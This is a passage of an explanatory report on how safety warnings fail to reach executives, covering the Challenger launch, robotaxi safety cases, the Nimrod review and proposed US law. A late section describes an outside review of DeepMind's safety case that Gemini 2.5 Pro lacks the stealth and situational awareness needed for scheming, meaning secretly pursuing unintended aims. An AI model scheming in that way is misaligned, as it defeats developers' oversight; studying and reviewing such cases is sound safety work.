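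The doubts that led to a halt also usually came with evidence that executives could see, such as a video of a sleeping driver, a failed test or a record of a break-in. An engineer who thinks nobody has tested the system enough has no such evidence to show. None of the cases clearly shows leaders stopping for that kind of doubt, though OpenAI now says it requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

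None of the published accounts describes leaders who wanted to continue but gave way to their own engineers. The researchers who tested GPT-6.1 may have won such an argument, or there may have been no argument. Because stopping is easy when everyone agrees, this is the largest gap in the case for trusting leaders to listen to engineers who disagree with them.

Outsiders can't work out from this list how often leaders stop, because the sample is unrepresentative. A company that fixes a danger before release may never mention it. Anthropic's rollback in February, for example, involved three days of training on an unreleased model and could easily have stayed private. If leaders make many such decisions, the public record makes them look more reckless than they are. But executives also don't publish the cases where they overrule an engineer and no accident follows. Companies also choose when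 to describe their halts, and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave their fullest accounts in a summer when they already had incidents to explain.

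## Why do warnings fail to reach or persuade the people who decide?

Leaders who halted a system usually had the evidence in front of them, but an engineer's warning often has to pass through several managers first. Suppose an engineer has recordings of near misses involving her company's self-driving cars. There may be a team lead, a head of department and a vice-president between her and the executive who could ground the cars, and any of them can weaken the warning or drop it. She may also decide to say nothing. If the warning does reach the executive, the executive can ask for proof that she doesn't have, or believe her and carry on anyway.

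### Staying silent

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees about problems they hadn't raised with their bosses. Thirty-four remembered at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

The interviewees could give several reasons. These are the consequences they feared:

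| Feared consequence of speaking up | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Getting a reputation as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| Damaging relationships they relied on | 27.5% |
| Changing nothing | 25% |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Hurting or embarrassing someone else | 20% |

Fewer people mentioned punishment than mentioned their reputation or the pointlessness of speaking up. Fear of punishment can still be reasonable, and Javier Medrano's lawsuit against Tesla is an example if his allegations are true. But laws that protect whistleblowers from dismissal can't stop colleagues from avoiding an engineer who speaks up, or make her boss listen.

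A whole team can also stay silent about a problem. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 believed colleagues knew about the same problem and were uncomfortable raising it too. One man at a non-profit organisation told the researchers, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything". An executive who hears no objections from a team like his could easily think everyone agrees.

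These results don't show how often people withhold safety warnings. The researchers recruited volunteers from part-time MBA classes and told them what the study was about, so people with a story to tell may have been keener to take part. Many worked in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising. People may be more willing to speak up when they expect a car to kill a pedestrian than when a colleague is lazy. And someone who kept quiet once may have spoken up many other times.

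Later research supports one of the explanations, that people often stay silent because they feel powerless. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports this finding from a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. Feeling powerless had less effect when employees thought their supervisor was open to suggestions, according to IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, uses the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can speak up without punishment or humiliation.

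Comparing companies by the number of warnings that become public can therefore mislead outsiders. A company with many recorded objections may have worse cars, or its engineers may be less afraid to put their objections in writing.

### Softening the message

Psychologists call people's reluctance to deliver bad news the "mum effect". Milliken and colleagues cite several older studies in which employees played down negative information when reporting to their superiors. Employees seemed most likely to do this when they wanted a promotion and didn't trust their boss, though the evidence was inconsistent.

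A middle manager has a boss too, so the same thing can happen at the next level. Suppose an engineer says, "The car will sooner or later hit someone crossing at night." Her manager reports that the team has some concerns about driving at night. The head of department then tells the vice-president that engineers are monitoring night-time performance. Nobody has lied, but the vice-president doesn't know that anyone expects the car to hit someone.

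Most warnings can fail to reach executives even if each manager passes on most of the warnings they receive. Suppose a warning has to pass through four layers of management, and each has a 70% chance of passing it on. The chance that it reaches the top is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%.

With two layers, 49% of warnings would arrive. If the company kept all four layers but also gave engineers a separate channel to the executive that worked 70% of the time, about 77% would arrive by at least one route. That figure assumes the two routes fail independently, which is optimistic. If everybody knows the chief executive shouts at people who bring bad news, both routes will probably fail together.

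### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers had argued against launching. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned the people involved, so the public has an unusually detailed account of how the warning failed.

The shuttle's two large booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them. On 27 January, forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. On the coldest previous launch, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and left jet-black grease behind it. Thiokol's engineers feared that colder rubber would be too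 stiff to seal the joint in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using cold O-rings to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

In a teleconference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran Marshall's booster project, thought Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 flights without one. He later testified that such a rule might have kept the shuttle on the ground until April.

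NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" compared with earlier flights. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder launch had left much more soot, but he had no further data. It was fair to ask him for figures, but less fair to count their absence against him, because he had spent the months since October trying to get measurements of how well the rings sprang back.

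Figures don't guarantee a hearing either. Robbie Miller's email at Uber included them, and the executives reportedly never replied.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, but both men stopped when they realised they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the decision without the engineers. When they rejoined the call, they described the data as inconclusive and recommended launching.

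Lund had changed his mind without any new evidence that the joints worked at 26°F. He told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his team couldn't. He realized only several days later that the burden of proof had reversed.

Nobody could have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints had held on the day of the launch. An engineer who claimed to have proved that the cold would make every joint fail would have been wrong. The engineers could show that the shuttle was about to fly in conditions that nobody understood, and before that night this would normally have been enough to stop it. Likewise, the engineer with the near-miss recordings can't prove that a car will hit someone tonight, because on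 most nights it won't.

The managers did have technical reasons for their decision. In tests, a ring with large pieces cut out of it had still sealed the joint, and the managers expected a second ring to seal if the first didn't. Two tests at 30°F had also gone well, although they used a test device instead of a real joint. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts. But these reasons suggested only that the joint would probably hold, which was a low standard with seven people on board.

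### Who never heard about it

Even after Thiokol changed its recommendation, more senior officials at NASA could have stopped the launch. They didn't know there had been an argument.

The warning began to weaken with the first phone call that afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and wanted NASA's senior officials to know. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call but heard only "some questions and issues". Reinartz decided not to tell the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich. He and Mulloy spoke to Aldrich late that night about the weather facing the booster recovery ships, but neither mentioned the O-rings, a problem Mulloy considered resolved at his own level.

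At about 5 a.m., the two men told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed to launch. Lucas later said he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. The launch director, Gene Thomas, also said he would have stopped it. Officials have good reason to say this after a disaster, but the claims are plausible because NASA routinely delayed launches for bad weather and had already postponed this one for high winds.

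Silence also played a part. When Reinartz asked on the teleconference whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, nobody spoke. Boisjoly disagreed, but he thought that the decision now belonged to management and that he had done all he could. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing with the NASA managers in the room but was told that the matter wasn't his concern.

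The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to please a major customer. It also criticised Marshall for tending to handle serious problems internally instead of reporting them.

### Getting used to a danger

The argument about the cold lasted one evening, but people at NASA and Thiokol had known for years that hot gas could damage the O-rings. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses an explanation from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who published a book about the launch ten years after the disaster. In what she called the "normalization of deviance", a part performs worse than its designers intended, nothing terrible happens, and people start to treat the worse performance as normal. The next time the part performs slightly worse, they compare it with last time instead of with the original design.

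NASA's records fit this description. Since 1982, the agency had classified the O-rings as parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after a flight returned with damage to a secondary O-ring, Marshall made the problem a formal reason not to launch. Mulloy then waived that restriction for six launches in a row. After the disaster, Aldrich searched the safety reviews and found that in an early one, reviewers had measured the erosion and expressed limited concern. In later ones, they noted only that it had happened again and was not a concern. Marshall's booster project did not count erosion as an anomaly, so it never logged the problem in NASA's system for tracking anomalies.

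The same thing could happen to the near misses at the engineer's company. The first time a car brakes late for a pedestrian, the team might spend a week investigating. By the fiftieth, "late braking, pedestrian, night" may be a category in a spreadsheet. The danger hasn't changed, but an engineer who raises it now seems to be complaining about something everyone already knows.

One objection to Vaughan's explanation is that it understates the managers' responsibility. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's harsher view that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident. Habit also explains the final evening less well, because the engineers were not used to launching in freezing weather and told the managers so.

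Both explanations may be partly right. Habit explains why the shuttle was still flying with those joints in January 1986, while pressure from Marshall better explains why Lund gave in. The two problems need different remedies. If managers get used to a danger, the company should write down in advance how many near misses would trigger a halt. But a written limit doesn't help much if the manager under pressure can waive it, as Mulloy did.

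### Believing the warning and continuing

Sometimes the executive understands the engineer perfectly and believes her. He may still decide that the company is better off taking the risk.

Suppose a defect has a 5% chance of causing a serious crash. The crash would cost the company $500 million in compensation and lost business, and society $1 billion in total, including the company's losses. Halting the service to fix the defect would cost $40 million.

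The company's expected loss from continuing is 5% of $500 million, or $25 million. That is less than the halt would cost, so an executive who counts only the company's money will continue. Society's expected loss is $50 million, which is more than the halt would cost, so halting is better for society as a whole.

In this example, the company gains from halting only if the chance of a crash is above 8%, while society gains if it is above 4%. Between those figures, the executive will overrule the engineer even if she is right and he understands her. To change his decision, the company would have to bear more of the cost of a crash, for example through larger fines or damages, because better communication wouldn't help.

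Softening the warning makes this worse. If her managers have lowered the 5% to 3% by the time it reaches the top, society's expected loss appears to be only $30 million, and even an executive who cares about everyone's losses would continue.

The calculation leaves out some things that should make executives more careful. A company can lose its permits after a single crash, as Cruise did, and a company that might not survive a crash should treat it as more expensive than the compensation alone. On the other hand, an executive who expects to leave within two years may have less reason to be careful, because the crash may happen after they have left.

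### Why leaders sometimes should overrule an engineer

In a large engineering team, someone almost always objects to a release. Suppose, again for illustration, that a company has 1,000 engineers and that each has a 1% chance of wrongly believing a safe release is dangerous. On average, ten will object to each safe release. If any objection could block a release, the company would almost never release anything, and its engineers would have less time for the real dangers.

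This also makes a correct warning hard to recognise. Hardy testified that the Challenger teleconference was much like discussions he had heard ahead of many earlier flights. To him, it may have seemed like one more technical disagreement that the usual process could settle.

According to Boisjoly, though, no engineer at Thiokol spoke in favour of launching Challenger, before or after the managers' private discussion, which was a clue that this warning was different. An executive should expect ten objections from 1,000 people even when nothing is wrong, but objections from nearly everyone who works on a part are much harder to dismiss as the usual dissent. An executive who hears that "some engineers have concerns" should ask how many of the people who know the part best disagree with those concerns.

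### Does delay cost lives?

Executives can also argue that the engineer is ignoring people who will die if the company follows her advice. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, so every month without safer cars means more deaths.

RAND, a research institute, made the best-known attempt to estimate how delaying automated cars would affect road deaths. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) describe a model that compares road deaths in futures with and without automated cars. The user chooses how safe the cars are when they arrive, how fast they improve, how quickly people adopt them and how much people drive. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves used the model to compare releasing cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars are nearly perfect.

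RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) estimates that if cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020 and become about 90% safer by 2035, they will save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are almost perfect, the cars will save 580,000, even though people adopt them faster. RAND ran 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives in most of them over the short term and in all of them over the long term.

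Early release does so well partly because Kalra and Groves expect the cars to improve faster when they drive more. They also didn't claim that regulators should allow any car that is slightly better than average. Kalra thought the standard should probably be somewhere between that and near perfection, because a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry and lead to the most deaths. RAND disclosed that her husband ran a company developing self-driving vehicles at the time and stated that he had no influence on the research.

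The model is a weak answer to the engineer because Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars start out 10% safer than human drivers. She doubts that her company's cars are that safe, and a calculation based on that assumption can't show that she is wrong.

A self-driving car's safety is also very hard to check. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a company would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how often its cars kill or injure people. They concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence before release. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, make a similar point about the first years of a service. US roads had about one death per 74 million miles, while robotaxi companies were then claiming perhaps one to three million miles each.

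Koopman and Widen also object that if the cars are at first more dangerous than human drivers, today's road users bear the risk for the benefit of future ones, without having been asked. They add that risk can shift from one group to another even when total deaths fall. They quote another researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but pedestrians might reasonably refuse the trade.

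The number of deaths a halt would cause also depends on what it delays. In RAND's comparison, a 20-year delay leads to 520,000 more deaths, or about 2,200 a month on average, but that assumes a delay to every automated car in the country. Suppose one company's fleet drives ten million miles a month and is 10% safer than human drivers. At one death per 74 million miles, pausing that fleet would lead to about one more death for every six years of the pause. A one-month halt could lead to many more deaths if it set the whole industry back by a month, but competitors would normally keep driving, and the company's own engineers could keep working on the software. The deaths caused by delay are therefore a strong argument against a law that bans automated cars until they are perfect, but a weak one against an engineer who wants one fleet off the streets at night until her team has fixed the braking.

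## What is in a safety case, and how much of it can the public read?

Test-driving alone can't show that a robotaxi will rarely kill anyone, so a company's safety case has to combine several kinds of evidence. Passengers deciding whether to ride would learn a lot from the safety case, but they usually can't read it.

### Claim, argument, evidence and scope

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim the company wants to show is true. The evidence is test results, crash records and other facts. The argument explains why this evidence is enough to support the claim, and the scope sets the conditions in which the argument holds, such as one city and one version of the software.

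The argument is easy to leave out. A company with 10,000 test reports doesn't have a safety case until somebody explains why those were the right tests and what a pass means. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, admits in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that a safety case is often just a store of evidence, with "no coherent thread" linking the evidence to the claim.

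The main claim also has to be about a result, because a claim about process, such as "We tested the car with the best available methods", could be true even if the car is dangerous.

Robotaxi companies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, more than any other standard. It calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment (quoted in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) describes UL 4600 as a catalogue of good practices. The standard lists topics that a company should consider, but the company chooses how to write and structure the case. Under UL 4600, "acceptable" means good enough to reach the level of risk determined in the safety case, so the company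 that writes the case also decides how much risk is acceptable.

A more general standard, ISO 15026-2, covers assurance cases for systems and software. An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it can also be about security or reliability. Neither standard limits how many collisions a robotaxi may have.

### A worked example: children near schools

Suppose a company wants to claim that its robotaxis yield to children near schools. This would be one of many claims in its full safety case, and it might read: "On roads beside schools in this city, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 25 mph, the car yields to any child who is crossing or about to cross."

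The company could break the claim into five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The car knows when it is near a school | A map of schools and their hours, with the date of the last check |
| It detects children early enough to stop | Track tests with child-sized dummies, and street recordings that include partly hidden children |
| It predicts when a child may step into the road | Comparisons of its predictions with what children in the recordings did |
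| It brakes hard enough | Brake tests at 25 mph with a full car |
| The company would notice if any of this changed | Records of near misses at schools, and proof that someone reviews them |

According to the argument, a car that does the first four things will yield, and the fifth will keep the claim true after the release. All five have to hold, because excellent brakes don't help if the car hasn't detected the child.

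The company has to define "early enough" as a distance. At 25 mph, a car that takes half a second to react travels 5.6 metres before it starts braking. If it then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it travels another 8.9 metres before it stops, for a total of about 14.5 metres. The company therefore requires the car to detect every child from at least 15 metres away.

Then an engineer finds recordings in which children stepped out from between parked cars and the car first detected them at 10 metres. At 25 mph, it would still have been travelling at about 18 mph when it reached them. Safety engineers call a fact like this a defeater. It defeats the second sub-claim, and therefore the whole claim, even if the car detected thousands of other children in time.

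The company could improve the sensors, or it could slow the cars to 15 mph when they pass parked cars near schools, so that they could stop in less than 7 metres. It could also claim only that the car yields as well as an attentive human driver would. That could be reasonable, because a person driving at 25 mph might not have stopped in time either. But an attentive driver might have slowed down before any child appeared, so the company would need new evidence for the weaker claim too. A low overall collision rate, which Cruise cited when reporters asked about children, wouldn't be enough to support either claim.

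### What have the companies published?

Waymo has published its method, its twelve criteria for a release and its crash data, but not its safety case. Favarò and colleagues describe their 2023 paper as "a methods paper, not a results paper". In *Waymo is taking on the task of writing a safety case*, Hawkins reports that Waymo's spokesperson, Julia Ilina, said companies typically share actual cases with regulators because they often contain "sensitive and business-critical information".

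The paper does show what a page of Waymo's case looks like. Staff fill in a table with columns for the context, the argument, a link to internal evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. Under counter-arguments, they have to describe alternatives and explain why they rejected them. In the school example, the recordings of late detection should appear under limitations.

Waymo has also published at least one pass mark. In its collision avoidance tests, the driving system has to match or beat Waymo's model of an attentive driver across groups of scenarios and road users.

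A parent could therefore find out how Waymo would organise a claim about children near schools. It would help the parent most to know whether Waymo makes such a claim, how early its cars detect a child and what its staff wrote under limitations, but that information isn't public.

Aurora, a self-driving company, published a framework for its safety case about two years before Waymo did. Cieslik and colleagues note that companies had until then been reluctant even to reveal the format of their cases. An Aurora spokesperson told Hawkins that Aurora was the only company committed to using progress on its safety case to decide when to start driverless operations. This commitment is useful because outsiders can ask whether the case was complete at launch. But a framework shows the structure of an argument without the evidence, so they would still have to take the company's word for the answer.

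Hawkins expected Zoox to prefer its own approach to Waymo's. Tesla has made its public argument mainly with safety statistics, some of which contained serious errors. Even an accurate statistic is evidence without an argument, so the reader has to work out what it shows about a particular street or danger.

### What did TÜV SÜD check?

In *Independent Audits of Waymo's Safety Case and Remote Assistance Programs*, Waymo describes a 2025 audit of its safety case programme by the testing company TÜV SÜD. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the whole process. They also interviewed staff several times to check that people followed the policies. They concluded that the programme met ISO 15026-2 and an industry consortium's best practice for assessing safety cases.

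TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case. Waymo's announcement doesn't claim that the auditors repeated any tests or judged the cars safe. In the school example, such auditors could confirm that the company had written the claim properly, linked it to evidence, listed its limitations and had a reviewer sign it. Even then, the car could still be detecting some children at 10 metres. Favarò and colleagues make the same point about their own work, writing that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS".

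Audits in other industries have had this weakness. A former railway inspector told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate (quoted in Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

Still, the audit gives outsiders evidence they couldn't get from Waymo's papers. A company could publish an impressive method and never use it, and TÜV SÜD's interviews make that less likely. A working process also matters for the engineer with the recordings, because it gives her a claim to challenge and obliges somebody to answer her. Test results depend on the process too, because if nobody controls changes to the software, a test of last month's version is weak evidence about the version now on the road.

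The public would learn more from the audit if Waymo published TÜV SÜD's full report. Waymo's announcement doesn't mention any weaknesses or recommendations, though auditors who spend months on a programme usually find some.

### Are there good reasons to keep a safety case secret?

Protecting trade secrets is the reason closest to the one Waymo's spokesperson gave. A rival could learn a lot from a company's recordings, sensor designs and simulation tools, and an attacker could learn from its security assessments. These risks justify withholding much of the evidence, but they are a weaker reason for withholding the claims and pass marks. If the company in the example published its 15-metre requirement and how often its cars met it, a rival would learn how well the system performed but not how to build one.

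The company's lawyers might worry more about the limitations column. If a car hit a child who had stepped out from between parked cars, the family's lawyers could use the column to show that the company had known about the problem. Sparing the company that embarrassment isn't a good enough reason for secrecy. But engineers who expect every sentence to appear in a lawsuit may describe a problem vaguely or leave it out, and then the executives would know less too. To avoid this, a company could publish the claims, scope and results, and show the candid notes only to outside reviewers who agree to keep them confidential.

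The public might also misread a safety case. The headline "Robotaxi company admits its cars detect some children late" would be accurate but misleading if human drivers noticed those children even later. Robotaxi companies already take this risk when they publish crash data, and they can reduce it by including the comparable figure for human drivers. A company that publishes only favourable comparisons also invites people to misread its safety record.

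These reasons support keeping parts of a safety case private, but not the whole document. A company that withholds evidence could at least disclose that it exists and which claim it supports. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends this, along with giving trusted reviewers controlled access to the evidence.

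### What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case?

A published safety case can still be wrong. The people who write it usually set out to show that the system is safe, and they may stop looking once they have enough evidence to say so. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The design had carried this risk for decades, and the aircraft's safety case was supposed to find such dangers.

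The British government commissioned *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) to investigate the causes. BAE Systems had written the safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. According to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, people widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and this assumption fatally undermined the process.

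The finished case left 40% of the risks open or without proper safeguards, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire started. The air force engineers and crews who worked with the Nimrod had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Officials accepted the case during a PowerPoint session, Haddon-Cave recalled in his 2017 speech. He called the case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" in a passage quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025).

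The Nimrod safety case was arguably worse than none, because officials who knew it existed could assume someone had dealt with the dangers. A passenger could make the same mistake on hearing that a robotaxi company has a safety case and that auditors have approved its process.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on managing dangers instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. He told the Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. However, the military regulator's manual still uses the name "safety case".

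Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general, not only the Nimrod's, tended to become self-fulfilling prophecies. The Ladbroke Grove inquiry had already heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes an appendix on the Nimrod in *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors.

### Can a company correct for its own bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that safety cases are a good basis for regulation. In a message headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, sent to a mailing list for safety engineers, she argued that the people who review safety cases suffer from the same confirmation bias as the people who write them. She thought detailed rules based on past accidents would be more effective than asking regulators to judge each company's argument. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, concludes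 from earlier research that writing an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

Leveson's proposal works better for brakes than for driving software. Regulators know from long experience how brakes fail, but they have few past accidents to draw on in writing detailed rules for how a robotaxi should predict a child's movements. For now, a company has to make at least part of the argument for its software's safety itself.

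Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reply that some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies only write them at the end of development. But they take confirmation bias seriously. Leveson has claimed that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison would be hard to interpret even if the figures were right, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous with or without a safety case, and governments may be more likely to require one in dangerous industries.

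The evidence that safety cases work is also thin. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on their effectiveness, though most practitioners consider them effective. Practitioners who have spent years writing safety cases may have a confirmation bias in favor of them.

Waymo has tried to reduce the bias in its safety case. Its authors are independent of the people who developed the test methods, and they have to write down problems and alternatives in the extra columns. Waymo also hoped that publishing its method would counter the suspicion that safety cases include only good news. The method is sensible, but an author can fill the counter-arguments column with objections that are easy to answer. Outsiders would have to read the entries to know whether Waymo's authors chose hard ones.

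Someone who wants the safety case to fail is more likely to find the hard objections. The engineers who argued with Leveson on the mailing list disagreed about much, but one participant wrote in a summary of the thread that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review.

### What does an outside review take?

Barrett and colleagues carried out such a review of an AI model's safety case. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do this, and would also need situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked both abilities. If a model needs both, showing that it lacks either one is enough.

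Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had expertise in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers relied on published material.

Throughout the review, the team tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody would simply adopt a colleague's view. Next they examined what the case covered, sketched the system it described and brainstormed ways the model could cause harm. Two people then went through every step of the argument looking for defeaters, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured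 arguments that the original case fails.

The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to choose their own threshold, which included more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in losses. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers then challenged one of the case's main premises, that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm. They cited a good counterexample, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 without anyone acting in secret. Another, a trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

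The team judged that only two of DeepMind's five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. The tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. A robotaxi company would face the same objection if its cars stopped for every dummy on a test track, because real children run, crouch and hide behind cars.

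The reviewers couldn't establish from the published material how DeepMind's staff supervised the model, which tools it could use or how much risk the company thought remained. If DeepMind had a full list of hazards or numerical safety targets, it hadn't published them with the case. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research.

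That last uncertainty matters for judging DeepMind because Barrett and colleagues held the case to the standard for a release decision, which would be too strict for a research paper. They also praised DeepMind for being unusually open about its argument and some of its weaknesses, and considered the gaps typical of the field. They worried that their review could discourage others from publishing, since companies that publish nothing avoid this kind of criticism.

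The review suggests that even a short look by experienced people is useful. Between them, the reviewers noticed on first reading many of the problems they later worked out in detail, and those with more experience noticed more. If they had been in closer contact with the people who wrote the case, they could have sent it back early and asked for the missing information instead of spending time reconstructing it.

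A full review of a robotaxi's safety case would probably need more access than DeepMind's reviewers had. For the claim about schools, reviewers would want to choose their own sample of recordings, including near misses, and measure when the car detected each child. They would also have to work faster, because a company that updated its software every month would release three new versions during a three-month review. The reviewers could examine the whole argument once and then check only the claims that each update affects, but they would have to rely on the company to tell them what had changed.

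## What do regulators and courts see that the public does not?

A law can require a company to give regulators a safety case it won't publish, and a judge can order it to give documents to people who are suing it. An employee can also take a warning to the government. Often only a few people see this evidence, and they may not be free to share it.

### What would companies have to hand over?

No U.S. federal law currently requires a robotaxi company to write a safety case. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require manufacturers to develop one before selling an automated driving system or putting it into interstate commerce. Sidley analysed a draft of the bill in January 2026, and Representative Bob Latta introduced it in February as H.R. 7390.

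The manufacturer would write the safety case itself, and the document would have to support "the conclusion of the manufacturer" that the system doesn't present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. It would cover the car's sensors and backup systems, its operational design domain, the company's hazard analyses and the pass marks it used. It would also have to explain how the car meets a list of competencies, such as detecting pedestrians and responding to them "appropriately". The requirement in the earlier school example to detect a child from 15 metres away would belong in this document, along with how often the cars met it.

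The bill gives NHTSA until 30 September 2027 to issue a rule requiring a safety case for each version of a driving system. As in the draft, NHTSA could ask to see the safety case, but nobody would have to approve it, or even read it, before the cars went on the road. If NHTSA missed the deadline, it would only have to explain why in a report to Congress.

The bill doesn't require anyone to publish a safety case. A company could also ask NHTSA to treat its safety case as confidential business information, as Tesla did with its Cybercab file. The same protections would cover crash information that NHTSA shares with state and local agencies, so a city official might know details of a crash in her city and be unable to tell residents.

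Three days after Latta introduced the bill, the subcommittee's chair, Gus Bilirakis, had a replacement text ready. U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) adds four "optional elements" that a safety case may include:

- how the company manages safety, and who is responsible for what
- how it checks software updates before releasing them
- how it monitors cars in use and investigates near misses
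- how it applies what it learns from incidents

Latta's version listed none of these, so the substitute mentions more good practices without requiring them. The engineer's near-miss recordings would fit most naturally under monitoring, which the company could leave out.

The substitute also changes what the safety case has to show. It replaces the phrase about unreasonable risk with a requirement that the system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety". The change may make little difference, even though the new wording looks weaker, because federal law already defines motor vehicle safety in terms of protecting the public from unreasonable risk.

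### What could states still do?

Both versions would stop a state from banning the sale or introduction of an automated driving system whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. States also couldn't require companies to report crashes to them. States would keep their powers over matters such as traffic law, registration, inspections and insurance, and people could still sue under the common law.

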